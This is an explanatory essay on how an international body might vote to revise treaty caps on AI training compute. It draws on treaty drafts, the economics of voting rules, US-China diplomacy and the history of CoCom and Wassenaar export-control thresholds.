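# Voting rules for an international body that revises AI compute limits

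## Compute limits and why someone must be able to change them

A compute limit is a treaty cap on the total computation a developer may use in one AI training run. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements around such a cap, because the AI systems they fear most also take the most computation to train. No government has adopted any of these drafts, and no international body has power over AI training. The right cap changes as the technology improves, and states will disagree about how far to move it. A lasting agreement therefore needs a procedure for raising or lowering a limit already in force, including a rule for counting votes.

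### Training computation

A developer trains a model by running a large body of text or other data through it and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. The usual unit for measuring the arithmetic this takes is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A limit in FLOP caps the total for the whole training run, whatever the speed of the hardware, so many chips working for a week can use up the same allowance as a few chips working for a year.

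*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). According to the paper, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the limit, so they would need nearly two years to reach it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the proposed limit.

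Compute limits use computation as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would rather cap capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it before training. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance, and inspectors can check the chips. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them use training computation, for similar reasons: more of it tends to bring more capability, and it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. They also report the main objection, that the link between computation and capability is an observed regularity and could change. This objection is a good one, and it is why a compute limit must be open to revision.

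### Why a fixed limit loosens, and why it may need raising

Developers keep improving model designs, data and training methods, so the same capability takes less computation to reach. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty fixes the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and this trend holds, a developer who stays within the limit can, after one year, train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after two years one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴. This multiple, 3 and then 9, is the delay factor. The same treaty would then permit a much more capable model. To hold the permitted capability constant, someone would have to cut the limit to a third of its value every year.

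The threefold figure is an average, and single advances can be much larger. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A body that revised its limit on a fixed timetable could miss a jump of that size. Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better algorithms, which would make revisions less urgent if the ban held. They sensibly still allow the limit to be changed, since a ban on research is probably harder to police than a ban on large training runs.

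Each cut makes violations harder to detect, though. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that if the owner makes no effort to hide a data centre, outside observers can mostly find it down to a size of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much worse below that. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open analysis. By the ratio of chips to FLOP given above, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven days. If the limit were cut to 10²³, 100 chips could reach it in the same time, in a facility that fits inside a 12-metre container. Lowering the limit therefore requires more intrusive inspection, and a government may resist it on those grounds even if it accepts the technical case.

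A limit may also need to go up. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low one because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and better evidence could show that it was too strict. They concede that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities, and they allow for exemptions above the limit in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They would consider lifting the restrictions under conditions that include strong controls on misuse and a record, over years, of researchers solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

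The drafters consider a limit that is too high harder to correct than one that is too low. If the limit stays too high for a year, a developer may train and publish a dangerous model that no later vote can recall, while a year with too low a limit delays some benefits. A government that thinks the danger is remote will worry more about a limit that is too low, which is one reason to expect revisions to be disputed rather than routine.

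### The limits in the main drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10²¹. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². They add a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training (further training of an existing model) because, by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded their main limit and many were free to download.

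Other drafters have chosen much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify limits. These are Scher and colleagues' draft and the 2025 versions of *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Scholefield and colleagues add Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which would reserve training runs in a middle band of compute for one international laboratory.

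| Draft | Prohibits training above (FLOP) | Restricts training above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ (regulation) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (approval and monitoring) |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ | none given |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ (international laboratory only) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |

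The lowest and highest prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an unrevised limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, in a little over six years, permit what 10²⁷ permits today. Miotti is an author of drafts at both ends of the range. His number went up between the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*, although better algorithms were a reason to lower it. Drafters evidently consider more than efficiency, plausibly including the size of existing models and the likely reaction of governments. An international body would face the same mix of technical and political arguments each time it reconsidered the limit.

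Domestic law contains similar thresholds, with milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither prohibited training above its threshold.

### Who would decide a revision

Most drafters have concentrated on setting the limit and enforcing it. Miotti's treaty is unusual in devoting a whole article to revisions. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit because, the treaty says, dangerous systems will need less computation over time. But the review conference would only discuss "possible changes". An international agency would adjust the limit, but it does not yet exist, and the parties commit only to negotiating its creation in good faith. The agency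 could also lift the limit if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy AI at or above human level.

The treaty has no amendment clause and no voting rule for either the conference or the future agency. It would enter into force after two ratifications. The lack of a voting rule would hardly matter with only two parties, since any majority would require both, but it would matter a good deal with twenty. A government that disliked a proposed limit could contest the voting procedure instead, and the conference would have to settle that dispute before it could vote on anything else.

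Scholefield and colleagues take a different approach in their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require audits of models above a compute threshold and a pause in development if the auditors found an unacceptable risk. They give no figure for the threshold and would leave AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries, to set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it. A fair argument for this is that the institutes have the technical staff and could probably act faster than a conference of diplomats.

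However, the listed provisions include no voting rule for the institutes. If some institutes wanted a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and others wanted 10²⁶, the provisions would not determine which applied. The institutes also answer to governments, so two states that disagree over the threshold could easily end up with institutes that disagree too. Scher and colleagues do specify a decision rule, under which each member of a small council holds a veto.

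Domestic regulators can revise compute limits more easily because one authority can decide, which makes frequent changes at least conceivable. Scholefield and colleagues note that the AI Act gives the task of revising its threshold to the EU AI Office, and that the Biden order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. They cite Heim and Koessler, who recommend revisions as often as every couple of months. At the threefold yearly rate, a fixed limit would loosen by about a fifth in that time. States that want an international body to act at a similar pace have to decide whose agreement it needs.

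An international body can use five basic voting rules, alone or in combination. Under consensus, the body adopts a decision without a vote if no member formally objects, so a member can let a decision pass without voting for it. A qualified majority is a required share of the votes above one half, such as two-thirds. A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts, for example one among developed states and one among developing states. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes according to a measure such as financial contribution or computing capacity. A veto lets one named member block a decision alone.

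### Where the leading AI states stand

Any voting rule has to be acceptable to the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues say that a treaty needs both of these leading AI states to be effective. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before a third party caught up. These 2025 estimates come from advocates of a halt, but it seems right that the two countries' participation matters most.

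The available counts of AI hardware are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, for 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million to China, or about 5.5% of the total. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, so the true Chinese figure could be higher. The breakdown by company does not give a total for the United States. Chips also differ in power, so a country's share of computing capacity may not match its share of chips.

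Neither government has publicly supported a binding limit on training, and the United States openly opposes the idea of an international regulator. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. An international body that could vote to tighten a limit on American companies would be a clear example of such regulation. At the same summit, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", so not all American allies share the American view.

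Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The agenda is modest, with four aims that Scott Bessent lists in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents.

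According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent also said, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. None of this is a negotiation over compute limits, and analysts do not expect one soon. Those interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but did not foresee comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

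China's position is harder to interpret, because it has founded an international AI organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the number of founding states has since risen to 38 and that China was the first to ratify. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

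WAICO's listed tasks do not include capping the compute used in training runs. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists them as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The same article says the founding agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but this is also the date of the Russian decree adopting it and may apply to Russia alone.

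Xi has said that AI should be "always under human control" and has called for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. A compute limit could serve those aims. But he has also criticised American restrictions on chip exports and warned against stretching the concept of national security too far. Drafts such as Scher and colleagues' would enforce their limits by tracking chips and controlling who may buy them. China would be part of that system rather than its target, but it would still have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. Its support for WAICO is weak evidence that it would accept them.

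## Why speed and willingness to join pull against each other

An international body can revise a limit quickly if few governments have to agree. The other members may then have to obey a limit they voted against, and a government that expects this may decide not to join. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, first for citizens and later for states. Their models are useful here but fit compute limits imperfectly, because a compute limit loosens when nobody acts and two members matter far more than the rest.

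### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing a vote

The economists Buchanan and Tullock described the basic trade-off in 1962, in a chapter called *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a member of a group choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The member picks the rule with the lowest total of two expected costs. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on the member. They are highest if any single person can act for the whole group, fall as more people have to consent, and reach zero under unanimity, since the member can then refuse anything harmful. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to consent. Nothing in the argument favours a simple majority over, say, 60% or 75%.

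Decision-making costs rise fastest near unanimity. If a proposal needs 14 votes out of 20 and one supporter demands too much, the others can look for a replacement. If it needs all 20, no replacement exists, and every member can hold out for a large share of the gains. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock cite American towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby properties can block an exception to the zoning rules. They consider it evident that 80% consent is much easier to get than 100%, but they offer no measurements.

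A more recent model, in Miettinen and Vanberg's (2023) *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, supports them on this point. Each bargainer can announce that it will reject any offer below a certain threshold, and the announcement binds with a given probability. Under unanimity, an inefficient outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if announcements are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Governments often make such announcements, for instance when they promise their legislatures not to accept a treaty without a particular clause.

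Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the analysis to states. They call the cost of being outvoted "exploitation costs", which Buchanan and Tullock count among external costs. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they explain that a higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because fewer states can be outvoted. They also expect groups of similar states to accept lower thresholds, since their members are less likely to want harmful things from each other.

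Posner and Sykes find every existing voting system unsatisfactory, and they blame this more on the difficulty of designing a good one than on the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on issues it cares about, at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought. They admit that it may be too new for states to adopt soon. For compute limits, the great powers are probably a bigger obstacle than Posner and Sykes suggest, because even a well-designed rule achieves little if the United States or China rejects it.

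Buchanan and Tullock's oil field example in *The Rule of Unanimity* comes closest to the case of AI. Several owners drill into a common pool, and each owner's drilling imposes costs on the others. An owner with more modern equipment than its neighbours may well want a collective limit on drilling. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, this owner may lose the vote and get a quota that suits the neighbours better. The United States could be in the same position. It might want a cap on everyone's training runs but object to the cap that a majority chose.

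The other owners could pay the modern owner for its consent. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if a change benefits the group overall, the winners can always afford to compensate the losers, so it would pass even under a unanimity rule if bargaining took no time or effort. In practice bargaining takes both, and Chinese restraint is perhaps the only compensation large enough to persuade the American government to hold back its own AI companies.

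Their theory also assumes that members cannot predict which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the theory has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. The United States and China can reasonably guess who would vote with them. Both would therefore judge a voting rule partly by who is likely to win under it, and the rule with the lowest total cost for an average member may satisfy neither.

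### How much a limit loosens during a delay

In most organisations a slow decision mainly wastes time, but a delay in revising a compute limit also does harm because efficiency keeps growing while the limit stays the same. The delay factor measures this harm by how much efficiency grows during the delay. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year and the delay lasts *t* years, the delay factor is *g* to the power *t*. If efficiency triples each year, a six-month delay gives a factor of 3 to the power 0.5, or about 1.7.

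| Yearly efficiency gain | 30-day delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 6 times | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 60 times | 1.4 | 7.7 | 60 |

The threefold gain is Ho and colleagues' estimate, which Scher and colleagues rely on. The sixfold and sixtyfold gains are assumptions that show how the result changes if algorithms improve faster. With a threefold gain, taking six months instead of 30 days leaves the limit somewhat looser, which members might tolerate. With a sixtyfold gain, the limit loosens by a factor of 7.7 over six months, compared with 1.4 over 30 days. Voting rules therefore matter more the faster algorithms improve. At the sixtyfold rate, even a 30-day procedure loosens the limit as much as a delay of nearly four months would at the threefold rate.

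The delay runs from when the limit last matched the capability that members meant to permit until a new limit takes effect. In that time, experts have to gather evidence, diplomats have to draft a proposal, and national parliaments may have to ratify the result. The voting rule affects only part of this delay. A body that decides by simple majority but meets once a year could easily be slower than one that needs unanimity and meets every month.

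A strict rule does harm mostly when votes fail. Suppose a body meets every six months and a proposal fails twice before it passes. The two failures add a year, and at the threefold rate the limit loosens by another factor of 3 in that time. The delay factor does not measure the harm from the opposite problem, when a limit should be raised but isn't.

### Why a state that loses a vote would comply

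A majority can outvote a government but has no police force to make it obey. Most models of voting assume that the losers comply. Maggi and Morelli (2006) drop this assumption in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* and ask which voting rules would survive without an enforcer. They set out the model in detail in a 2003 draft.

In the draft, members vote repeatedly on whether to take a joint action, which works only if every member takes part. Each member gains a benefit *B* if it works. Taking part costs some members less than *B* and others more, and only the member knows which group it is in. As an invented example, let *B* be 1, the low cost 0.6 and the high cost 1.8. A supporter then gains 0.4 from the action and an opponent loses 0.8. Among 20 members, the total gain exceeds the total loss when at least 14 are in favour. If somebody could enforce the result, a threshold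 of 14 votes would therefore be the best rule for members who do not yet know which side they will be on.

Without an enforcer, the six members on the losing side are each tempted to save 0.8 by ignoring the decision. In Maggi and Morelli's model, one defection ends cooperation for good, so a member compares what it saves today with everything it would lose later. It complies if

high cost − *B* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × *U*

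where *U* is the average gain a member expects from each decision under the rule. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. Suppose *U* is 0.1. If δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9, which exceeds 0.8, and the member complies. If δ is 0.8, future cooperation is worth only 0.4 and the member defects. The others can foresee this, so majority voting breaks down and unanimity is the best rule left. Unanimity needs no enforcement because the group acts only when every member wants to.

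Raising the threshold therefore does not make outvoted members more likely to comply, unless the body requires unanimity. If it required 18 votes instead of 14, it would outvote members less often, but a member on the losing side would still save 0.8 by defecting. The result is this stark partly because the model gives every opponent the same loss. Still, a very high qualified majority might reassure the leading AI states enough to join, but it would give them no extra reason to obey after a defeat.

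Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting is easier to sustain when governments are stable and patient, the organisation decides often, and members tend to want the same things. A compute body would decide often, since it might have to revise its limit several times a year. But its members would probably want different things, given how far apart the American and Chinese governments are on regulating AI at all.

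They also consider organisations that handle both high-stakes and low-stakes issues. For middling values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity for high stakes and majority voting for low stakes, which is roughly how the European Union works. A compute body could try to copy this by making many small revisions. At the threefold rate, cutting the limit by about 9% every month has the same effect as cutting it by two-thirds every year, and a single 9% cut sounds technical. But a government that objects to the yearly total will probably notice that twelve monthly cuts add up to it.

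Payments to the losing side make majority voting easier to sustain, but majority voting still fails if governments care too little about the future. The payments also give a proposal's supporters a reason to vote against it, in the hope of being paid.

Real compute limits would differ from the model in ways that mostly make the problem worse. Maggi and Morelli set free-riding aside by assuming that a member who does not take part receives no benefit. But a state that secretly broke a compute limit would still benefit from the safety created by everyone else's restraint. Even a government that had voted for the limit might be tempted to cheat, so inspections would be necessary under any voting rule.

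On the other hand, some enforcement is possible. A small state that imports all its chips could hardly defy the chip controls that Scher and colleagues propose. The controls would work less well against China, which is building up its own chip industry, and hardly at all against the United States. The uncertainty about compliance is therefore mostly about China and the United States.

Maggi and Morelli treat all members as equals, but they briefly discuss what might change if some were more powerful. A member that would lose little if the organisation collapsed is harder to punish. They suspect that the best rule would then sometimes give a veto only to the powerful members. They present this as an initial intuition, without proof, so it only modestly supports a great-power veto.

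### Which rules organisations have chosen

Governments have faced this choice hundreds of times. Blake and Payton (2015), whose findings Forethought summarises, recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Around 45% started with majority voting (including qualified majorities), about 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted votes. How democratic the founding members were had no significant effect on which rule they chose.

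Organisations with more founders are much less likely to choose unanimity. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation with five founders and no special features has about an even chance of choosing it. With fifteen founders the chance is about a quarter, and above forty it is close to zero. Blake and Payton think larger groups avoid unanimity because they fear gridlock, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's account of decision-making costs.

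An organisation's subject also affects which voting rule it chooses. An organisation that deals with international security is 48 percentage points more likely to choose unanimity than an otherwise similar one. A bank or fund is 76 points more likely to choose weighted votes, since it cannot work without its main contributors. Having a great power among the founders raises the chance of weighted voting by 8 points.

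These patterns point to different voting rules for a compute body. With twenty or more founders, it would resemble the organisations that choose majority voting, but it would also deal with security, where states prefer unanimity. It would depend on two members as heavily as a development bank depends on its largest contributors, which is an argument for weighted votes.

There is some precedent for states accepting faster voting rules. According to Forethought, the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were the first international organisations to adopt majority voting. States gave up their vetoes because the unions had narrow powers and tended to be run by technical experts, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. Governments are unlikely to regard setting a compute limit as a narrow power, because the limit would decide which AI systems a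 country may build, even though a number in FLOP looks like something experts could settle. Forethought describes its overview as a rough note by a non-expert that draws heavily on conversations with language models, so its historical claims deserve some caution.

Blake and Payton's data have a more serious limitation here. They show which voting rules governments chose when they founded an organisation, but not how quickly it then made decisions. They also leave out organisations that were never founded because governments could not agree on a voting rule, and a compute body might well end up among these.

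### When a state would join

The argument so far leads to a simple joining condition. A state joins if

*b* − *c* > *o*

where *b* is the benefit it gets from a limit that keeps pace with better algorithms, *c* is the expected cost of having to obey decisions it opposes, and *o* is the value of staying out. Slow decisions reduce *b*, because the limit loosens in the meantime. Rules that speed up decisions usually do so by letting the body overrule more of its members, which increases *c*.

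Either majority voting or unanimity can keep a state from joining, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that for one state *b* is 10 and *o* is 4. If it expects to lose one important vote in five under majority voting, and each defeat does it 20 units of harm, *c* is 4. The state is left with 6, which is more than *o*, so it joins. If each defeat does 40 units of harm instead, *c* is 8, and the state is left with 2 and stays out. Under unanimity *c* is zero, but the state also stays out if long delays cut *b* from 10 to 3. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that a person may accept collective decisions only if the voting rule is neither too easy nor too hard to satisfy.

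A faster voting rule can therefore make a state more willing to join if the body would otherwise be too slow to be worth joining. Speed and willingness to join conflict only once the body is fast enough to be useful, and the conflict is strongest for states that expect to be outvoted often.

The value of staying out, *o*, also differs a good deal between states. If either the United States or China refused to join, the other would probably refuse too, so for each of them *o* is roughly the value of an unrestricted race. A government that expects to win that race will assign *o* a high value. A small state with few chips could stay out and still benefit from a limit on large states, but it might lose access to imported chips.

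Letting members leave can reduce *c*. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that decide unanimously. They interpret a free right of exit as insurance for weak states against later policy changes. This could work well for a small member of a compute body, because its departure would have little effect on the others. But the limit would probably not survive the departure of a leading AI state, so the threat of leaving would give such a state something close to a veto, regardless of the treaty's voting rules.

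A formal veto would remove *c* for a leading state, with almost no disadvantage to that state if it alone held one. But neither leading state is likely to accept a body in which only its rival has a veto, so the realistic comparison is between two vetoes and none.

Suppose the United States and China would each approve four out of five revisions, independently of each other. Both would approve only 64% of revisions. The United States would block the 20% it opposes, which is why it wanted a veto, but China would block another 16% that the United States supports. If the body votes every six months and algorithmic progress continues at the threefold annual rate, each failed cut lets the limit loosen by another factor of 1.7. Both states are then exposed to whatever the other trains under the looser limit, and to anything built elsewhere. Giving both states a veto therefore has a drawback for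 a government that wants the limit to work, and faster algorithmic progress makes this drawback worse.

Delays caused by vetoes do much less harm to a government that thinks the limit is too strict. Because the limit loosens by itself, such a government gets what it wants whenever a cut fails, whoever blocked it. It would mind its rival's veto only when it wanted to raise the limit outright. This is a problem for advocates of compute limits, because the government that most wants a veto may be the one that the delays harm least. That government would still need some reason to join, such as wanting inspectors in its rival's data centres.

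### The test case

An invented example makes the voting rules easier to compare. A body with twenty members is voting on whether to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of its current level. The cut would make up for one year of progress at the threefold rate, about seven months at the sixfold rate, or a little over three months at the sixtyfold rate. The members' shares of computing capacity are also invented, because the available counts of AI chips are too incomplete to supply real ones.

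| Members | Share of compute | Group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | developed |
| China | 16% | developing |
| Three medium-sized states | 2% each | developed |
| Four small states | about 1% together | developed |
| Eleven small states | about 3% together | developing |

The fifteen small states split 4% equally. Eight members count as developed and twelve as developing. In each of the four line-ups, every member that does not oppose the cut votes for it.

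| Line-up | Opposed to the cut | Votes for and against | Compute share opposed | Developed states in favour | Developing states in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States | 19 to 1 | 74% | 7 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| B | China | 19 to 1 | 16% | 8 of 8 | 11 of 12 |
| C | Ten developing states other than China | 10 to 10 | about 3% | 8 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| D | The United States and five other developed states | 14 to 6 | 77% to 81% | 2 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

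In line-ups A and B, each of the two leading AI states in turn is in a minority of one. In line-up C, both want the cut and half the membership does not, perhaps because poorer countries fear that a lower limit would keep them from ever developing their own advanced AI. In line-up D, most of the United States' wealthy allies side with it. The result for line-up D is a range because it depends on which five developed states join the United States.

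The test case assumes that a member opposed to the cut will use whatever power the rule gives it, whether a formal objection, a vote against or a veto. Real governments would bargain first, and a state might drop its opposition in return for a smaller cut or a later starting date. The rule would also affect how they bargain, since a government that knows it will lose has more reason to compromise than one that can block the cut alone.

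## Consensus: every member can stop a change

Under consensus, any member of a compute body could block a revision. Consensus also has the closest precedent of any voting rule, because governments have used it for decades to revise numerical limits on the computers their companies may export.

### How a body decides without voting

A member government or the body's technical staff would draft a revision, and delegates would send it to their capitals for comment. The chair would then talk privately to the governments with doubts and change the text until they seemed ready to let it through. Once they did, the chair would ask a meeting of all the members whether anyone objected. If nobody did, the chair would declare the revision adopted. Some organisations replace the meeting with a written notice and a deadline for objections.

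Consensus suits governments that have mild doubts about a change. Suppose 17 members want to cut the limit and three think the cut is slightly too deep but don't want to quarrel with Washington or Beijing over it. If the treaty required a unanimous vote, all three would have to vote yes for the cut to pass, and their critics at home could hold the vote against them. Under consensus, they can stay silent or read out a statement of their doubts, and the cut still passes. A delegation that misses the meeting doesn't block the cut either.

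Treating silence as consent helps a revision pass only when opposition is weak. A government that firmly opposes a revision can block it under consensus just as it can under unanimity, although it has to object openly and by name. That may deter a small state from objecting alone, but it would hardly deter the United States or China.

### CoCom's limits on computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, on what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc, including how powerful an exported computer could be. In July 1984 CoCom raised that limit by half, to a "processing data rate" of 48, according to a press report of the time, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. A technical committee was to settle the details in September, and each government would then have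 to change its own regulations.

Six months later, American officials disagreed about what CoCom had decided. Defense Department officials called 48 a red line, beyond which mainframe exports were effectively banned. In *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Commerce Department officials replied that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line and that the figure only triggered closer scrutiny. The disagreement may only reflect rivalry between the departments, but negotiators often use vague wording to get everyone's consent. A limit in FLOP seems harder to make vague, but delegates who could not agree on a number might agree on one if they left open which computation counts towards it, for example, whether to include computation used to generate training data.

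By the early 1990s governments were rating computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Tech Monitor reported an American plan to raise the threshold below which computers needed no licence from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS. The government meant to persuade its CoCom allies to do the same, but American law required it to act alone if they had not reached a consensus after four months. The allies therefore knew that they could delay the largest member only briefly.

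In September 1993 the Clinton administration went further. It immediately freed computers of up to 194 MTOPS and proposed a level of 500 to CoCom, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). The proposal apparently did not pass in that form, since the US national-security limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it jumped to 2,000. By March 2002 the multilaterally agreed level had reached 28,000 MTOPS, as the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) noted when it brought other American controls into line. That is more than a hundred times the 260 MTOPS of four years earlier, so consensus can produce very large changes when every member wants them.

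CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their restrictions in place in the meantime. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they did not reach consensus on the new organisation until December 1995.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement's threshold

The successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members promise to control exports of everything on the lists, and each uses its own laws to do so. Russia is a member and China is not. The group has revised its lists almost every year since 1996. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the American export-control agency, explains that members approve changes by consensus at the annual plenary meeting.

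Since 2005 the limit for computers has used a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines it as

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

where *R* is the highest rate at which each processor can add or multiply numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS, or WT. Under the current limit of 70 WT, a machine with 78 vector processors, each performing a trillion operations per second, needs a licence. A machine with ordinary processors of the same speed would need 234 of them to cross the limit. Adjusted peak performance is therefore a measure of speed, unlike FLOP.

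The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes how the measure came about. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap mass-market chips could do very fast, so it overstated some computers' scientific power by as much as a factor of two. Critics had suggested alternatives since 1999. The US Departments of Defense and Energy tested candidates in 2004, the United States proposed a limit of 0.75 WT in April 2005, and the plenary agreed to it that December. The US government chose a figure high enough to exempt the kind of machine China could already build from off-the-shelf parts, because controlling such machines achieved little.

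Changing the measure therefore took about six years from the first suggestions, although the final proposal took only eight months. The new measure has since become outdated too, because AI developers do most of their training with short numbers, which the formula ignores. A chip that could handle only short numbers would score zero. A compute body could face the same problem if FLOP stopped being a good guide to capability, and under consensus a single member could keep the old unit in use.

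Members have raised the limit seven times since 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* documents list rises from 3.0 to 8.0 WT (2013), from 16 to 29 WT (2017), and from 29 to 70 WT (2021). The table gives the limits before and after the 2009 and 2015 raises.

| Agreed at the plenary | Limit (WT) | Years since last change | In American rules | Months from agreement to American rules |
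|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | new measure | April 2006 | 4 |
| December 2009 | between 0.75 and 3.0 | 4 | April 2011 at the earliest | at least 16 |
| December 2011 | 3.0 | 2 | July 2012 | 7 |
| December 2013 | 8.0 | 2 | August 2014 | 8 |
| December 2015 | between 8.0 and 16 | 2 | September 2016 | 10 |
| December 2016 | 16 | 1 | August 2017 | 8 |
| December 2017 | 29 | 1 | October 2018 | 11 |
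| December 2021 | 70 | 4 | March 2023 | 15 |

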